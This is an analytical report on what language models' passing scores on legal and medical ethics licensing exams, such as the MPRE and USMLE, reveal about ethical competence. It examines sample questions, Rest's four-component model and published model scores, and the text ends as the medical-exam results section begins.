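# What Language Models' Passes in Professional Ethics and Licensing Exams Show About Ethical Competence

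## What the exams test and what a licence adds

A professional ethics exam tests candidates on the standards of conduct that members of a profession, such as lawyers, doctors or psychologists, must follow. To get a licence to practise, candidates sit one of these exams or answer ethics questions inside a broader exam. Researchers have put the same kinds of question to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some models have scored above the pass mark for humans. What does it mean when a program passes an exam that admits people to a profession partly on their ethics?

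The exams' makers claim less for them than the word "ethics" suggests. Licensing bodies also require a person to show more than a pass in these exams before letting them practise.

### The exams

American lawyers take the Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination (MPRE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes and offers three times a year. According to NCBE's *About the MPRE*, every US jurisdiction except Wisconsin and Puerto Rico requires the exam for admission to the bar, though Connecticut and New Jersey accept a law school course on professional responsibility instead. Each jurisdiction sets its own passing score. NCBE (2026) counted 19,651 examinees at the March 2026 sitting. According to Chase College of Law's *About the Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination*, many candidates take the exam while they are still students, so they often pass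 before they have had a client.

Candidates have two hours to answer 60 questions, of which 50 count towards the score. NCBE is trying out the other ten, and candidates cannot tell which ones they are. For each question, candidates pick the best of four options, and they lose no points for a wrong answer. Random guessing would get 12 or 13 of the 50 scored questions right on average.

NCBE's *Preparing for the MPRE* lists the law that the exam covers, mainly the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct and Model Code of Judicial Conduct, along with leading court decisions and rules of procedure and evidence. The exam doesn't test a change to the Model Rules until at least a year after the association approves it, and until then questions may still test the old version. On matters outside the disciplinary rules, the correct answer follows the majority view in case law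 and statutes. The exam tests a local rule only if the question includes its text. A lawyer from a state with an unusual rule could therefore be marked wrong for an answer that is correct in her state.

In American medicine, ethics questions are part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of exams that doctors take in steps. The USMLE (2024) content outline lists "medical ethics and jurisprudence" under the social sciences. Topics under that heading include informed consent, a patient's capacity to make decisions, advance directives, confidentiality, truth-telling, organ donation, and the duty to report a colleague who is impaired or has committed misconduct. Many of the topics, such as involuntary admission and the reporting of child abuse, are as much law as ethics. Other sections of the outline cover related topics, such as consent for research (under research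 ethics, next to biostatistics) and telling patients about an error (under patient safety).

Ethics questions make up a small part of the USMLE. USMLE's *Step 1 Exam Content* lists communication and interpersonal skills at 6 to 9 percent of the first exam and applying basic science concepts at 60 to 70 percent, with no separate category for ethics. For Step 2 CK, the later exam on clinical knowledge, *How to prep for ethics patient safety questions in Step 1*, by the test-preparation company AMBOSS, places ethics and patient safety together in a social sciences section worth 10 to 15 percent. A candidate could therefore miss most of the ethics questions and still pass by doing well on physiology and diagnosis. This means that a model's USMLE pass is almost no evidence of how well it handles medical ethics questions, which have to be scored separately to find out.

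A situational judgement test (SJT) describes a workplace dilemma and asks the candidate to rank, rate or select possible responses. An item might describe a junior doctor who discovers that a colleague keeps leaving shifts early, then list five things she could do, several of them defensible. Medical schools and training programmes use SJTs mainly to choose among applicants, who usually get their licence later. The answer key is typically based on the opinions of a panel of experienced practitioners, whereas the key to an MPRE question is based on law.

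Other professions test ethics too. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme for investment professionals has a section on ethical and professional standards, the North American licensing exam for psychologists covers ethical and legal issues, and California requires marriage and family therapists to pass a separate exam on law and ethics.

### What the examiners claim

According to NCBE, the MPRE measures knowledge and understanding of established standards for lawyers' conduct and "is not a test to determine an individual's personal ethical values." These standards are a body of law that disciplinary authorities apply when they punish lawyers. Courts also apply it when they disqualify a lawyer from a case, rule on what a client may keep confidential, or decide a malpractice suit.

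On that description, a candidate who thinks half the Model Rules are misguided can get full marks, while an honest person who has never read the rules on holding clients' money will do badly. Neither result would be a fault in the exam, because someone who holds other people's money for a living ought to know the rules about it, however honest they are. If the exam works for models as it does for people, a model's pass on the MPRE could establish at most that the model knows and understands the standards. NCBE does say "understanding", which is more than the ability to recite them.

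The general theory of licensing exams is more ambitious. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025), a chapter in the standard handbook of educational measurement, describes these exams as a way to inform decisions about whether a candidate can perform effectively at a given level of practice. For a licence, that level is entry to the profession. The aim is to protect the public by requiring a minimum of competence, and test developers start from the requirements of the job so that they can have more confidence in the link between the score and the work. But they establish that link for candidates who have usually completed a course of training, and for whom the exam is the last or nearly the last step before working with clients.

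### The rest of the licence

A licence is a government agency's permission to work in an occupation. As Margolis and colleagues explain, the agency usually requires an education, a period of supervised work, and one or more exams. State medical boards in the United States require all three for doctors.

People have long disagreed about whether professionals should have to pass a licensing exam in addition to completing their training. Faculty at professional schools often argue that a degree from an accredited programme should be enough proof of minimum competence. Their critics reply that schools have reasons to keep weak students, including tuition fees, and that the public needs an independent check. In the middle of the nineteenth century, some licensing requirements in medicine and law lapsed, partly because people trusted the schools, but that trust had faded by the end of the century.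 Both sides assume that candidates will be trained, and neither proposes the exam as a substitute for training.

Bar applicants also face a "character and fitness" review, in which investigators examine their past conduct, including any criminal record, debts or cheating at school. NCBE offers these investigations to bar authorities as a service separate from its exams. In the MPRE's copyright notice, NCBE warns that candidates who disclose exam questions may lose their scores and that the bar may also refuse their applications on character grounds. An applicant who answered every question about honesty correctly could therefore still be denied a licence for selling the questions afterwards.

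Lawyers and doctors remain subject to discipline throughout their careers. Colleagues are part of this oversight, and the USMLE expects candidates to know about the duty to report an impaired or dishonest doctor. Muriel Bebeau, a researcher in dental education at the University of Minnesota, studied dentists whom a licensing board had sent for ethics instruction after disciplinary action. Bebeau (2008) reports in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* that these dentists commonly could not accurately describe what their profession expected of them, including the responsibility to monitor one another. Dentists of exemplary reputation could describe it clearly. The groups were small and hand-picked, and the disciplined dentists had all held licences, but the contrast is a reason to examine people on the standards, because not knowing them seems to go with getting into trouble.

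A language model that passes the MPRE has met one of these requirements. It has not completed years of supervised practice, and it has no licence that a board could revoke. Developers do test their models before release and can correct or withdraw them afterwards, which loosely corresponds to supervision and discipline, but an exam score does not measure how well they did so. Bar examiners can test only knowledge of the rules because other people assess the rest of a human applicant, whereas a model may be judged on its exam pass alone.

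### The parts of ethical competence

The rest depends on how one defines ethical competence. Here it means being able and disposed to act well in a role, and it has four parts: knowing the rules, noticing that an ethical question has arisen, judging what to do, and doing it. This division draws on a model that James Rest (1941–1999), a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set out in a 1983 handbook chapter. The model is now a common starting point in research on professional ethics education.

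Rest asked what "must we suppose has happened psychologically" when a person behaves morally (quoted by NCPRE, a research ethics centre at the University of Illinois). His answer was that the person has interpreted the situation as a moral one, reasoned about which course is right, decided to carry it out, and then carried it out. Welfel (1996) gives the list in nearly these terms. The four components are usually called moral sensitivity, moral judgment, moral motivation and moral character, though some writers call the last one implementation. In a 1999 article she wrote with Rest, Bebeau recommended that researchers use these four in place of the older division into thinking, feeling and acting.

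The table lists Rest's components beside the four parts and illustrates them with a case that falls under the USMLE's heading of the impaired physician. In this case, a junior doctor meets a surgeon who smells of alcohol and is on the way to the operating theatre.

| Part of ethical competence | Component in Rest's model | What it takes in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the rules | None of its own; it feeds sensitivity and judgment | She knows that doctors must report an impaired colleague |
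| Noticing the issue | Moral sensitivity | In a busy corridor, she registers the smell as a danger to a patient |
| Judging what to do | Moral judgment | She decides whom to tell, and that stopping the operation comes before any report |
| Doing it | Moral motivation and moral character | She puts the patient ahead of the reference she needs from the surgeon, makes the call, and holds to it when he objects |

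The fit is imperfect, partly because Rest has no separate component for knowledge of rules, though he and his colleagues later came close to one. His best-known instrument, the Defining Issues Test, is a questionnaire on how people reason about moral dilemmas, and it concerns their broad ideas of how a society should organise cooperation. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, conceded that people may not be able to deduce what to do in a specific case from such abstract ideas. They wrote that people use intermediate-level concepts for this, such as informed consent, confidentiality and due process, which courses in professional ethics often teach. Two of these three concepts appear by name in the USMLE outline. So the exams cover concepts that people need when they make real decisions, not just trivia about rules.

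The other mismatch is that "doing it" covers two of Rest's components, because wanting to do the right thing and managing to do it can fail separately. One lawyer sees that she must withdraw from a case but stays on for the fee. Another tries to withdraw but does it so badly that the client turns up in court alone. Bebeau notes that a lapse can come from a deficiency in any one of the four capacities, so even someone with a fully formed professional identity will now and then miss a moral problem, or see it and handle it badly. Observers see only the behaviour, so they call the person unethical.

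"Motivation" is an awkward word for a language model, since people disagree about whether such a system wants anything. The definition of ethical competence above does not depend on settling this, because a system counts as disposed to do something if it reliably does it in the situations where it matters. Bebeau has a stricter standard, by which behaviour that conforms to professional norms is ethical only if the person has reflected on it and chosen it.

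Rest hypothesized that the four components are distinct, and early studies found the abilities to be independent of one another. If he was right, a student who reasons well about dilemmas may still be bad at spotting one. This matters for testing because an examiner could infer the other components from the easiest one to measure only if they all rose and fell together. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) revisited the hypothesis with records from five cohorts of dental students, 385 people in all, who had taken a separate measure of each component during an ethics curriculum.

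Evidence of this kind can make the four abilities look less connected than they are, because dental students are a selected group who probably differ less among themselves than people in general, and because every such measure contains noise. Still, the connection would have to be very strong before a mark for knowledge and judgment could stand in for a measure of noticing and doing. The data also come entirely from people. The four abilities might be more or less closely connected in a language model than in a dental student, and an exam that measures only one or two of them can't show which.

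## What an exam question asks for: the rule or a judgment

A question on the MPRE begins with a fact pattern, a paragraph or two describing something a lawyer or judge has done. The call, a one-sentence question, then sets what candidates must decide, such as whether the attorney is "subject to discipline" or her conduct was "proper". Candidates choose from four options, each of which pairs a verdict with a reason, in the form "Yes, because" or "No, because".

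NCBE's *MPRE Sample Test Questions* contains 15 questions and an answer key. Fourteen questions offer two "yes" answers and two "no" answers, and the other offers one "yes" and three "no" answers. A candidate who gets the verdict right usually still has to choose between two reasons, and gets no credit for choosing the wrong one. So the exam tests whether candidates know why the rules allow or forbid something, which is harder than knowing whether they do.

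NCBE's *MPRE Key Words and Phrases* (2019) defines the phrases used in the exam's questions. "Subject to discipline" means that the conduct would expose an attorney to discipline under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, or a judge to discipline under its Model Code of Judicial Conduct. "Proper" and "may" set a stricter standard. The conduct must not expose anyone to discipline, and it must not conflict with the text, comments or preamble of the Model Rules or the Model Code, or with generally accepted principles of the law governing lawyers. Questions can also ask whether a court could sanction or disqualify the attorney, or whether she could face civil or criminal liability. Of the 15 sample questions, eight ask about discipline, six ask what is proper, and one asks whether a lawyer has to report her partner's fraud.

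On the MPRE, "Was her conduct proper?" is a question about published law, though in ordinary speech it would invite a moral opinion. Candidates can study that law beforehand, and examiners can cite it if someone disputes the answer key. None of the question phrasings that NCBE defines is about what a good lawyer would do.

### Two official questions

In question 3, an attorney represents a chemical company whose waste is reasonably certain to cause substantial bodily harm if anyone disposes of it improperly. The company's president tells her that a new employee has mistakenly dumped some of it behind the plant, in ground that feeds the city's water supply. She warns him that the company could face civil and criminal liability and advises him to tell the city immediately. He refuses because he is afraid of bad publicity. She tells him that she thinks his decision is immoral, and he still refuses.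 She then withdraws from representing the company and reports it to the authorities. Is she subject to discipline? In paraphrase, the options are:

- A: yes, because she learned of the dumping in confidence and could not reveal it without the company's consent
- B: yes, because the company did not act intentionally
- C: no, because she reasonably believed that the president was behaving imprudently and immorally
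- D: no, because she reasonably believed that the dumping was reasonably certain to cause substantial bodily harm

The correct answer is D. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6*, a lawyer must not reveal information relating to the representation of a client without the client's express or implied consent, unless one of seven exceptions applies. The first exception covers information the lawyer reasonably believes she must reveal to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. Option A gives the general rule but omits this exception. Option B would tempt someone who remembered the exceptions for financial harm, which require a crime or fraud by the client. The exception for bodily harm has no such condition, so it also covers accidents.

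Only option C mentions morality, and it is wrong because no exception covers clients who are merely immoral. A candidate who cared only about the people drinking the water could still have chosen D, because the legal reason for D is also the best moral reason for it.

Applying the rule and making a judgment can lead to different answers, as in question 13. A state attorney general tells a health-care corporation that it is under investigation for defrauding Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The corporation hires an attorney to investigate the allegations, advise it, and defend it in court if necessary. An employee tells the attorney that the corporation routinely inflates its bills on its president's orders and is still doing so, and the records confirm it. The attorney informs the general counsel and the board of directors, but the board decides to do nothing.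 He knows that the fraud will continue and is reasonably certain to cause the corporation substantial injury, so he discloses it to the attorney general without asking the employee for consent. The answer in the key is B, that he is subject to discipline because the corporation had hired him to investigate the allegations and defend it against them.

The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023) covers lawyers who represent organisations. Under paragraph (b), a lawyer who knows of a violation that is likely to injure the organisation substantially must usually refer it upward, if necessary to the highest authority, which in question 13 is the board. Paragraph (c) applies if the board fails to deal with a clear violation of law that the lawyer reasonably believes is reasonably certain to cause the organisation substantial injury. He may then reveal what is necessary to prevent that injury,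 even where Rule 1.6 would forbid it. The facts of question 13 meet all these conditions. A candidate who knows only paragraphs (b) and (c) will choose between C, which clears the attorney because he went to the board first, and D, which clears him because the injury was reasonably certain.

Both are wrong because paragraph (d) withdraws the permission for information about a lawyer's work investigating an alleged violation for the organisation, or defending the organisation or its people against a claim arising from one. Rule 1.6 still applies, and none of its exceptions fits, because nobody faces death or bodily harm and the corporation was not using the attorney's services to commit the fraud. Option A, under which he acted wrongly by not getting the employee's consent, fails because his client is the corporation, not the employee.

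A decent person with no legal training might not reach this answer, because the two attorneys behaved in much the same way. Each found that a client was doing serious harm, tried and failed to persuade the people in charge, and then told the authorities. The verdicts differ because of what the second attorney was hired to do, not because one case involved poisoned water and the other stolen money. If the corporation had hired him for general regulatory advice and he had come across the same bills, paragraph (c) would have protected him.

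The exception does have a rationale. In the preamble to the Model Rules, reproduced in *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers*, the American Bar Association argues that people are more likely to seek legal advice, and so to heed their legal obligations, if they know that what they say will stay private. A company that expected its own investigator to report it might never hire one. Someone who thought about this for long enough might guess that some exception exists, but moral intuition would not supply its terms and would pull many people towards C or D.

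### What the rules permit and what is best

Under Rule 1.6(b), a lawyer "may" reveal information. According to the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 473* (2016), this permits disclosure but does not require it. Under the association's notes on the scope of the Model Rules, a lawyer should not face discipline for choosing not to act when a rule uses "may." So the attorney in question 3 would also have escaped discipline if she had kept quiet, unless some other law required her to speak.

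Suppose two attorneys face the facts of question 3. One reports the dumping, and the city shuts off the water supply. The other withdraws from the case and tells nobody, and people keep drinking the water. If NCBE asked whether each attorney was subject to discipline, the answer would be no both times, but most people would think the two had behaved very differently.

To decide whether to speak in such a case, a lawyer has to consider how soon the waste will reach the taps and whether anyone else is likely to find out. The president might change his mind overnight, or the company might have a board that would overrule him. She also has to consider whether her clients will stop telling her about accidents once they know she has reported one. The waste seems to make this case easy, but the decision gets harder as the danger becomes smaller or less certain. The Model Rules leave that decision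 to the lawyer whenever the exception applies.

The American Bar Association acknowledges this in the preamble, where it writes that many difficult issues of discretion arise within the framework of the rules and that lawyers must resolve them through "sensitive professional and moral judgment" guided by the rules' basic principles. The notes on scope add that the rules do not "exhaust the moral and ethical considerations that should inform a lawyer". The association therefore expects lawyers to use moral judgment on the issues that the exam leaves out.

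NCBE couldn't close this gap by writing harder questions of the same kind, because an answer key must be based on an authority, and the rules don't rank the acts they permit. The examiners could ask which of two permitted acts is better, but they would have to base the key on a panel's opinions, as the makers of situational judgement tests usually do.

Flatt notes in *Disclosing the Danger* that every state has some form of the exception for death or serious injury, but some require disclosure and others only allow it. Under North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016), a lawyer must reveal what she believes reasonably necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, so the silent attorney would break the rule there. Rules on reporting a corporate client vary too. A comment to the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client*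 lets a lawyer disclose information to prevent a crime by an organisation, so the attorney in question 13 might have had a defence in that state. The equivalent rule in the D.C. Bar's *Rules of Professional Conduct* gives lawyers for organisations no extra permission to disclose.

The Model Rules have changed. An earlier version of Rule 1.6 allowed a lawyer to reveal a danger to life only if the harm was imminent. FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers' Competing Obligations*, a column from the week of the change, describes a hypothetical lawyer whose client has dumped plutonium that will poison the groundwater, though perhaps not for years. She had to keep the secret under the old rule but could reveal it under the new one. A candidate who believed all along that she should speak would have answered wrongly before the change and correctly after it, though neither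 the danger nor his ethics had changed.

How lawyers use their discretion matters because many of them seem reluctant to disclose client confidences. Leslie Levin, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, surveyed lawyers in New Jersey and reports in *The MPRE Reconsidered* (1997) that few had disclosed confidences even where this was necessary to prevent substantial harm to others. She cites the survey as evidence that lawyers do not follow even rules that require disclosure.

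### What the 15 sample questions demand

The table sorts the sample questions by what a candidate has to do to find the right option. Some questions require recalling a rule, and others require recalling an exception to one. Application means working out how a known rule applies to the facts, and weighing means comparing considerations on both sides where no rule settles the matter. Most questions involve more than one of these, so the table classifies each one by the step that separates the right option from the most tempting wrong one. The classification is this report's, not NCBE's, and another reader might place two or three questions differently.

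| What the question demands | Questions | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of a rule | 2, 7, 8, 12, 14 | 5 | A lawyer may not recommend a settlement that stops her from representing the client later (question 8) |
| Recall of an exception | 3, 4, 5, 9, 13 | 5 | A judge may consult another judge about the law without telling the parties, if she decides the case herself (question 4) |
| Application to facts | 1, 6, 10, 11, 15 | 5 | Whether a bank that is owed money by a client has a right to his settlement from an unrelated case (question 6) |
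| Weighing of considerations | None | 0 | |

In Question 8, a husband offers his wife a divorce settlement on condition that her attorney never represents her again in disputes over the decree. The wife wants to accept, and the attorney reasonably believes that the offer is better than anything a court would award her. The correct answer is that recommending the settlement was improper, because it restricts the attorney's right to represent the wife in future. One of the wrong options is that the recommendation was proper because it was in the wife's best interest. Although the situation could be a real dilemma, a candidate doesn't need to weigh the wife's interest against the restriction to answer correctly, and one who does may well get it wrong.

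Question 11 comes closest to requiring weighing. An attorney truthfully advertises that he has won five jury verdicts of over a million dollars each in medical malpractice cases, and adds a disclaimer that past results do not guarantee future ones. Candidates have to decide whether the advertisement could mislead people. The official answer is that he is not subject to discipline, because the disclaimer prevents unjustified expectations. Someone could reasonably object that few injured people read disclaimers closely, but candidates are still judging whether the facts meet a standard, not choosing between two permitted acts.

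These proportions may not hold for the live exam, because the NCBE chose the samples and warns that they do not represent all the material covered. But the absence of weighing is probably not an accident. Levin explains that before the MPRE began in 1980, states that examined this subject used essay questions, and candidates' results depended on the examiners' idiosyncratic views. The NCBE meant its multiple-choice exam to address this. Questions with one defensible answer are fairer to candidates, but examiners who write them have to avoid cases on which well-informed lawyers disagree, and those include many of the cases that call for judgment.

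### Medical questions

Medical licensing exams have no single code equivalent to the Model Rules. Their questions also differ, typically asking for the "most appropriate" next step or thing to say. USMLE's *Sample Test Questions Step 1* (2026) tells candidates that other options may be partially correct, but only one is best.

Some of these questions can still be answered with a rule. Varsity Tutors' *Ethics, Communication, And Special Populations*, a commercial set of practice questions for Step 2 CK, includes one about a patient who has refused treatment although a proxy has consented to surgery. The options are to consult the hospital's ethics committee, operate on the proxy's consent, formally assess the patient's decision-making capacity, or provide palliative care. The correct answer is to assess capacity, because a doctor has to establish whether a patient lacks it before overriding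 a refusal. In the table's terms, this is recall of a rule about the order of steps. The harder part comes during the assessment, when the doctor has to decide whether the patient understands the relevant information and appreciates his own situation. A doctor who knows the rule could still find it hard to judge the capacity of a frightened man who can repeat the risks but insists that they don't apply to him.

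The official USMLE booklet also has a question about a patient who refuses treatment. A man with irritable bowel syndrome visits his doctor for the third time in six months. He doesn't believe in taking medication and has turned it down before. The candidate picks the doctor's reply from five options, which range from asking what he hopes the doctor can do for him today to telling him that nothing can help if he keeps refusing. No rule determines the best reply, so this question comes closer to testing judgment than any of NCBE's 15. But the choice is easier than it would be with a real patient, because candidates don't have to think of the reply themselves and can rule out two of the five by their unfriendly tone alone.

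Candidates can also use medical knowledge to rule out some wrong answers. USMLE's *Step 1 Sample Test Questions* web page gives an example in which a woman with raised blood pressure and a family history of diabetes wants to become pregnant. The correct opening statement is an offer to review ways of improving her own health first. The wrong options include assurances that she is in good health, or that she should have no problems if she starts insulin. A candidate with good clinical knowledge could reject both without being particularly sensitive to patients.

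### How much reasoning the questions take

Critics of the MPRE have complained about which rules it covers and how much candidates have to memorise. Levin took the exam after years of practising and teaching law and found that her knowledge made it harder. One question was whether a defence attorney must correct a prosecutor who mistakenly tells a sentencing judge that the defendant has no prior convictions. Levin's answer was no under the two sets of model standards that the exam then used, no under New York's rules, and "maybe yes" under New Jersey's. The exam has since dropped the older set of model standards for questions about discipline. Levin also quotes a South Dakota judge who wrote that students preparing for the exam "must become buzzword artists". She concluded that the exam's value is "far more symbolic than real", though she thought it had been a step in the right direction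 and had made applicants learn some basic rules.

In *No Comment*, Raymond objects to testing the comments that accompany each rule. She argues that they have grown long and complex, and that new lawyers shouldn't have to memorize them. Anyone who remembered one comment to Rule 1.6 could answer question 3 without any reasoning. The Oregon State Bar quotes this comment, which gives the example of a client who has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. A lawyer who knows of this may tell the authorities if there is a present and substantial risk of serious disease and disclosure is necessary to reduce it. Both the comment and the question may also have been in a language model's training data. A correct answer alone doesn't show whether a candidate remembered or reasoned, so researchers have also tested models on altered questions.

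The exam tests legal reasoning of the kind lawyers do in their work, as well as memory. A candidate who has never seen the facts of question 13 has to identify the client, check each condition in paragraph (c), notice what the corporation hired the attorney to do, and see that two of the options give true reasons that don't affect the answer. In question 6, the candidate has to see that a client can owe a bank money without the bank having any right to the particular cheque in his lawyer's account. Confusing the debt with a right to the cheque would harm clients. Someone who can apply the rules to unfamiliar facts has a large part of what a lawyer needs to behave properly.

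The rules also contain standards that nobody can apply mechanically, such as the requirement that a lawyer "reasonably believe" that harm is "reasonably certain". In *The Interplay Between the Duty to Maintain Client Confidences and Courthouse Security*, Bassingthwaighte tells lawyers worried about a potentially violent client that generalised discomfort is not enough. How much more a lawyer needs depends on the client and the threat, and two careful lawyers could disagree about it, so applying the rule takes judgment in the everyday sense.

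Some sample questions leave a little of this judgment to the candidate. Question 11 does so with the disclaimer, and in question 15 the candidate must decide whether an attorney may publicly call a prosecutor with two years' experience unready to be a judge without having looked into his record. (The attorney may, because the opinion was honest and candid.) But in the two questions about disclosure, the examiners have already made the judgment. Question 3 describes the waste as "reasonably certain to cause substantial bodily harm", nearly the wording of the rule, and in question 13 the attorney "knew" that the fraud would continue. A practicing lawyer would have only the president's account of where the waste went, and perhaps a conflicting one from the plant manager, and would have to decide how certain the harm was before she could apply the exception.

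## How language models have scored

### The legal ethics exam

Few researchers have tested language models on questions like the MPRE's. The best-known result comes from LegalOn's *Generative AI Passes the Legal Ethics Exam*, published in November 2023, so its scores don't reflect current models. Dru Stevenson, who teaches professional responsibility at South Texas College of Law Houston, wrote 500 simulated questions in the MPRE's format and style, and LegalOn put them to four models. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 74 percent correctly, Anthropic's Claude 2 67 percent, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 49 percent, and Google's PaLM 2 42 percent. LegalOn estimated that human candidates average 68 percent and that pass marks range from 56 to 64 percent, depending on the jurisdiction. By those estimates, GPT-4 and Claude 2 would pass in every state that requires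 the exam.

The human figures are estimates because NCBE reports scaled scores, adjusted for the difficulty of each exam form, rather than percentages. LegalOn had to estimate how many correct answers a given scaled score represents. In March 2026 the national mean scaled score was 97.4, and jurisdictions' passing scores ranged from 75 to 86. LegalOn's human average is also for the real exam, and Stevenson's questions may be easier or harder than NCBE's. According to Fox Business' *AI chatbot beats most aspiring lawyers on national legal ethics exam*, an NCBE spokesperson told Reuters that the organisation could not assess the claim that GPT-4 can pass its exam.

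The scores are also subject to sampling error, because the 500 questions are a sample of all those Stevenson could have written, and a different 500 would have produced slightly different scores. The usual 95 percent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For Claude 2, p is 0.67 and n is 500, so the margin is 4.1 points and the interval runs from about 63 to 71 percent. This includes the strictest estimated pass mark, 64 percent, so Claude 2 might have failed at that mark on a different set of questions. GPT-4's interval, 70 to 78 percent, is above every estimated pass mark and the estimated human average.

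LegalOn's press release describes the test as 100 simulated exams. If each had 60 questions, like the MPRE, LegalOn must have used each of Stevenson's questions about 12 times on average. Repeating questions shows whether a model answers them consistently, but it doesn't make the sample of questions larger.

Luck matters more for a candidate who sits the exam once, because only 50 questions count. The table gives each model's chance of passing a single sitting, assuming the estimated pass marks are right and the model answers each question correctly with the probability LegalOn measured. A candidate would need 28 correct answers at the lowest estimated pass mark and 32 at the highest.

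| Model | Score on 500 questions | 95% interval | Chance of passing at 56% | Chance of passing at 64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 70–78% | Over 99% | 96% |
| Claude 2 | 67% | 63–71% | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49% | 45–53% | 20% | 2% |
| PaLM 2 | 42% | 38–46% | 3% | Under 1% |

Claude 2 would pass about three out of four attempts in the strictest states, and GPT-3.5 would pass about one in five in the most lenient states. A human candidate who knew the rules equally well would have the same chances of passing.

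GPT-4's accuracy varied by subject. Fox Business, citing Reuters, reports 91 percent on conflicts of interest and 88 percent on the client-lawyer relationship, but 72 percent on safekeeping clients' funds and 71 percent on communications about legal services, which include advertising. GPT-4 scored 74 percent overall, so with two subjects near 90 percent, it must have averaged below 74 percent on the subjects that the news reports leave out, unless conflicts and client relationships made up a tiny share of the questions. Safekeeping may therefore not have been one of the weaker topics, although LegalOn presented it as one. The subject scores are also less precise than the total. If 25 of the 500 questions were about safekeeping, the margin of error on that 72 percent would be about 18 points either way.

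LegalOn sells AI software that reviews contracts and used its press release to promote one of its products, so it had a commercial interest in a pass. But it was fairly careful in interpreting the result. Daniel Lewis, its US chief executive, said, "We are not suggesting that AI knows right from wrong", and also disclaimed any suggestion that moral principles guide AI's behaviour. According to the study, the best models could apply settled ethical rules as effectively as aspiring lawyers. That reasonably describes what MPRE questions test, if the simulated questions resemble the real ones.

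The press release is less careful about the models' preparation, calling the test "zero shot" and defining that as no prior training in legal ethics. The term normally means only that the prompt contains no worked examples. The Model Rules are easy to find online, so all four models' training data probably included them.

There seems to be no published MPRE-style score for any model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest result is from a test on the multistate bar exam, which covers subjects such as contracts and torts rather than professional conduct. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 questions, for scores of roughly 89 to 94 percent. Descrybe was launching a competing product, which it reports got all 200 right. Current models would probably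 also beat GPT-4's 74 percent on Stevenson's questions, but this is a guess because no one seems to have tested them.

### Written law exams since 2025

TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* reports that law professors at the University of Maryland gave eight of their spring 2025 final exams to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. They graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. It got three A+s, an A, an A-minus, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, the professors had judged that GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned between a B+ and a D.

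Grading on the curve compared o3 with people who answered the same questions, which LegalOn's study did not do. But the professors probably knew which answers were o3's, since they planned to have the registrar paste AI answers into the exam software the next time so that they could grade "truly blindly".

The professors could explain two of the low grades. In secured transactions, they had not given o3 an important part of the instructions. In administrative law, o3 relied on *Chevron*, a leading case on when courts should defer to government agencies, because its training data did not include the decision overruling it. A model could make the same mistake in legal ethics if it had learned only the old version of Rule 1.6.

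A year later the professors repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, set to reason for even longer. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* reports two A+s, five grades of A or A-minus, and a B+. The professors saw no noticeable improvement over o3 and suggested that progress on legal tasks might be levelling off, but they acknowledged that with only eight exams the result could be noise.

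A leaderboard of open-ended legal tasks from Scale Labs, an AI evaluation group, only partly supports their suggestion. OpenAI's o3 scores 48.6 and its much newer GPT-6 Astra scores 48.4, so OpenAI's models seem to have stalled on these tasks. But the leading model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, scores 61.6.

Maryland's finals covered subjects such as tax and administrative law, so the grades mostly measure general legal analysis. The best evidence from a written exam on legal ethics itself comes from India, where only an Advocate-on-Record may file a case in the Supreme Court. To qualify, lawyers need four years of practice and a year of training under an existing Advocate-on-Record, and must then pass four written papers, one of them on advocacy and professional ethics.

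Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, had three models write answers to the 2023 exam. They paired each model's script with that of the year's top human scorer, and five Advocates-on-Record marked the pairs without being told which was which. On the ethics paper, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 72.0 across the five graders and the top scorer averaged 72.4. Three of the graders gave Gemini the higher mark. The other two models, DeepSeek R1 and Gemma 3, averaged 64.3 and 59.1.

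Gemini did best relative to the human on the ethics paper. It trailed by 13 marks on practice and procedure and by 12 on leading cases. The researchers left out the fourth paper, on drafting, after an examiner called Gemini's trial attempt "not evaluable" because it broke the court's formatting rules.

Gemini's near tie on ethics is impressive because Gemini was compared with the best candidate of the year, and most of those who passed presumably wrote weaker papers. It also had to write an answer instead of choosing one from four. But the comparison uses only one script from each side, and the graders disagreed, giving Gemma's ethics paper marks from 41.5 to 66. They may also have guessed which scripts came from models, since they complained of an "AI-sounding" style and of answers that opened with phrases like "As an aspiring Advocate on Record".

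Across the papers, graders also complained that the models padded their answers with irrelevant material. Juvekar and colleagues interpret this as difficulty identifying and prioritizing the important issues, which human candidates learn to do because their time is limited. A multiple-choice exam would hardly reveal this weakness, because each question specifies the issue to decide.

### Medical licensing exams

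Researchers have published far more scores for medical licensing exams than for legal ethics exams. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies into a single estimate, came out in late 2025.

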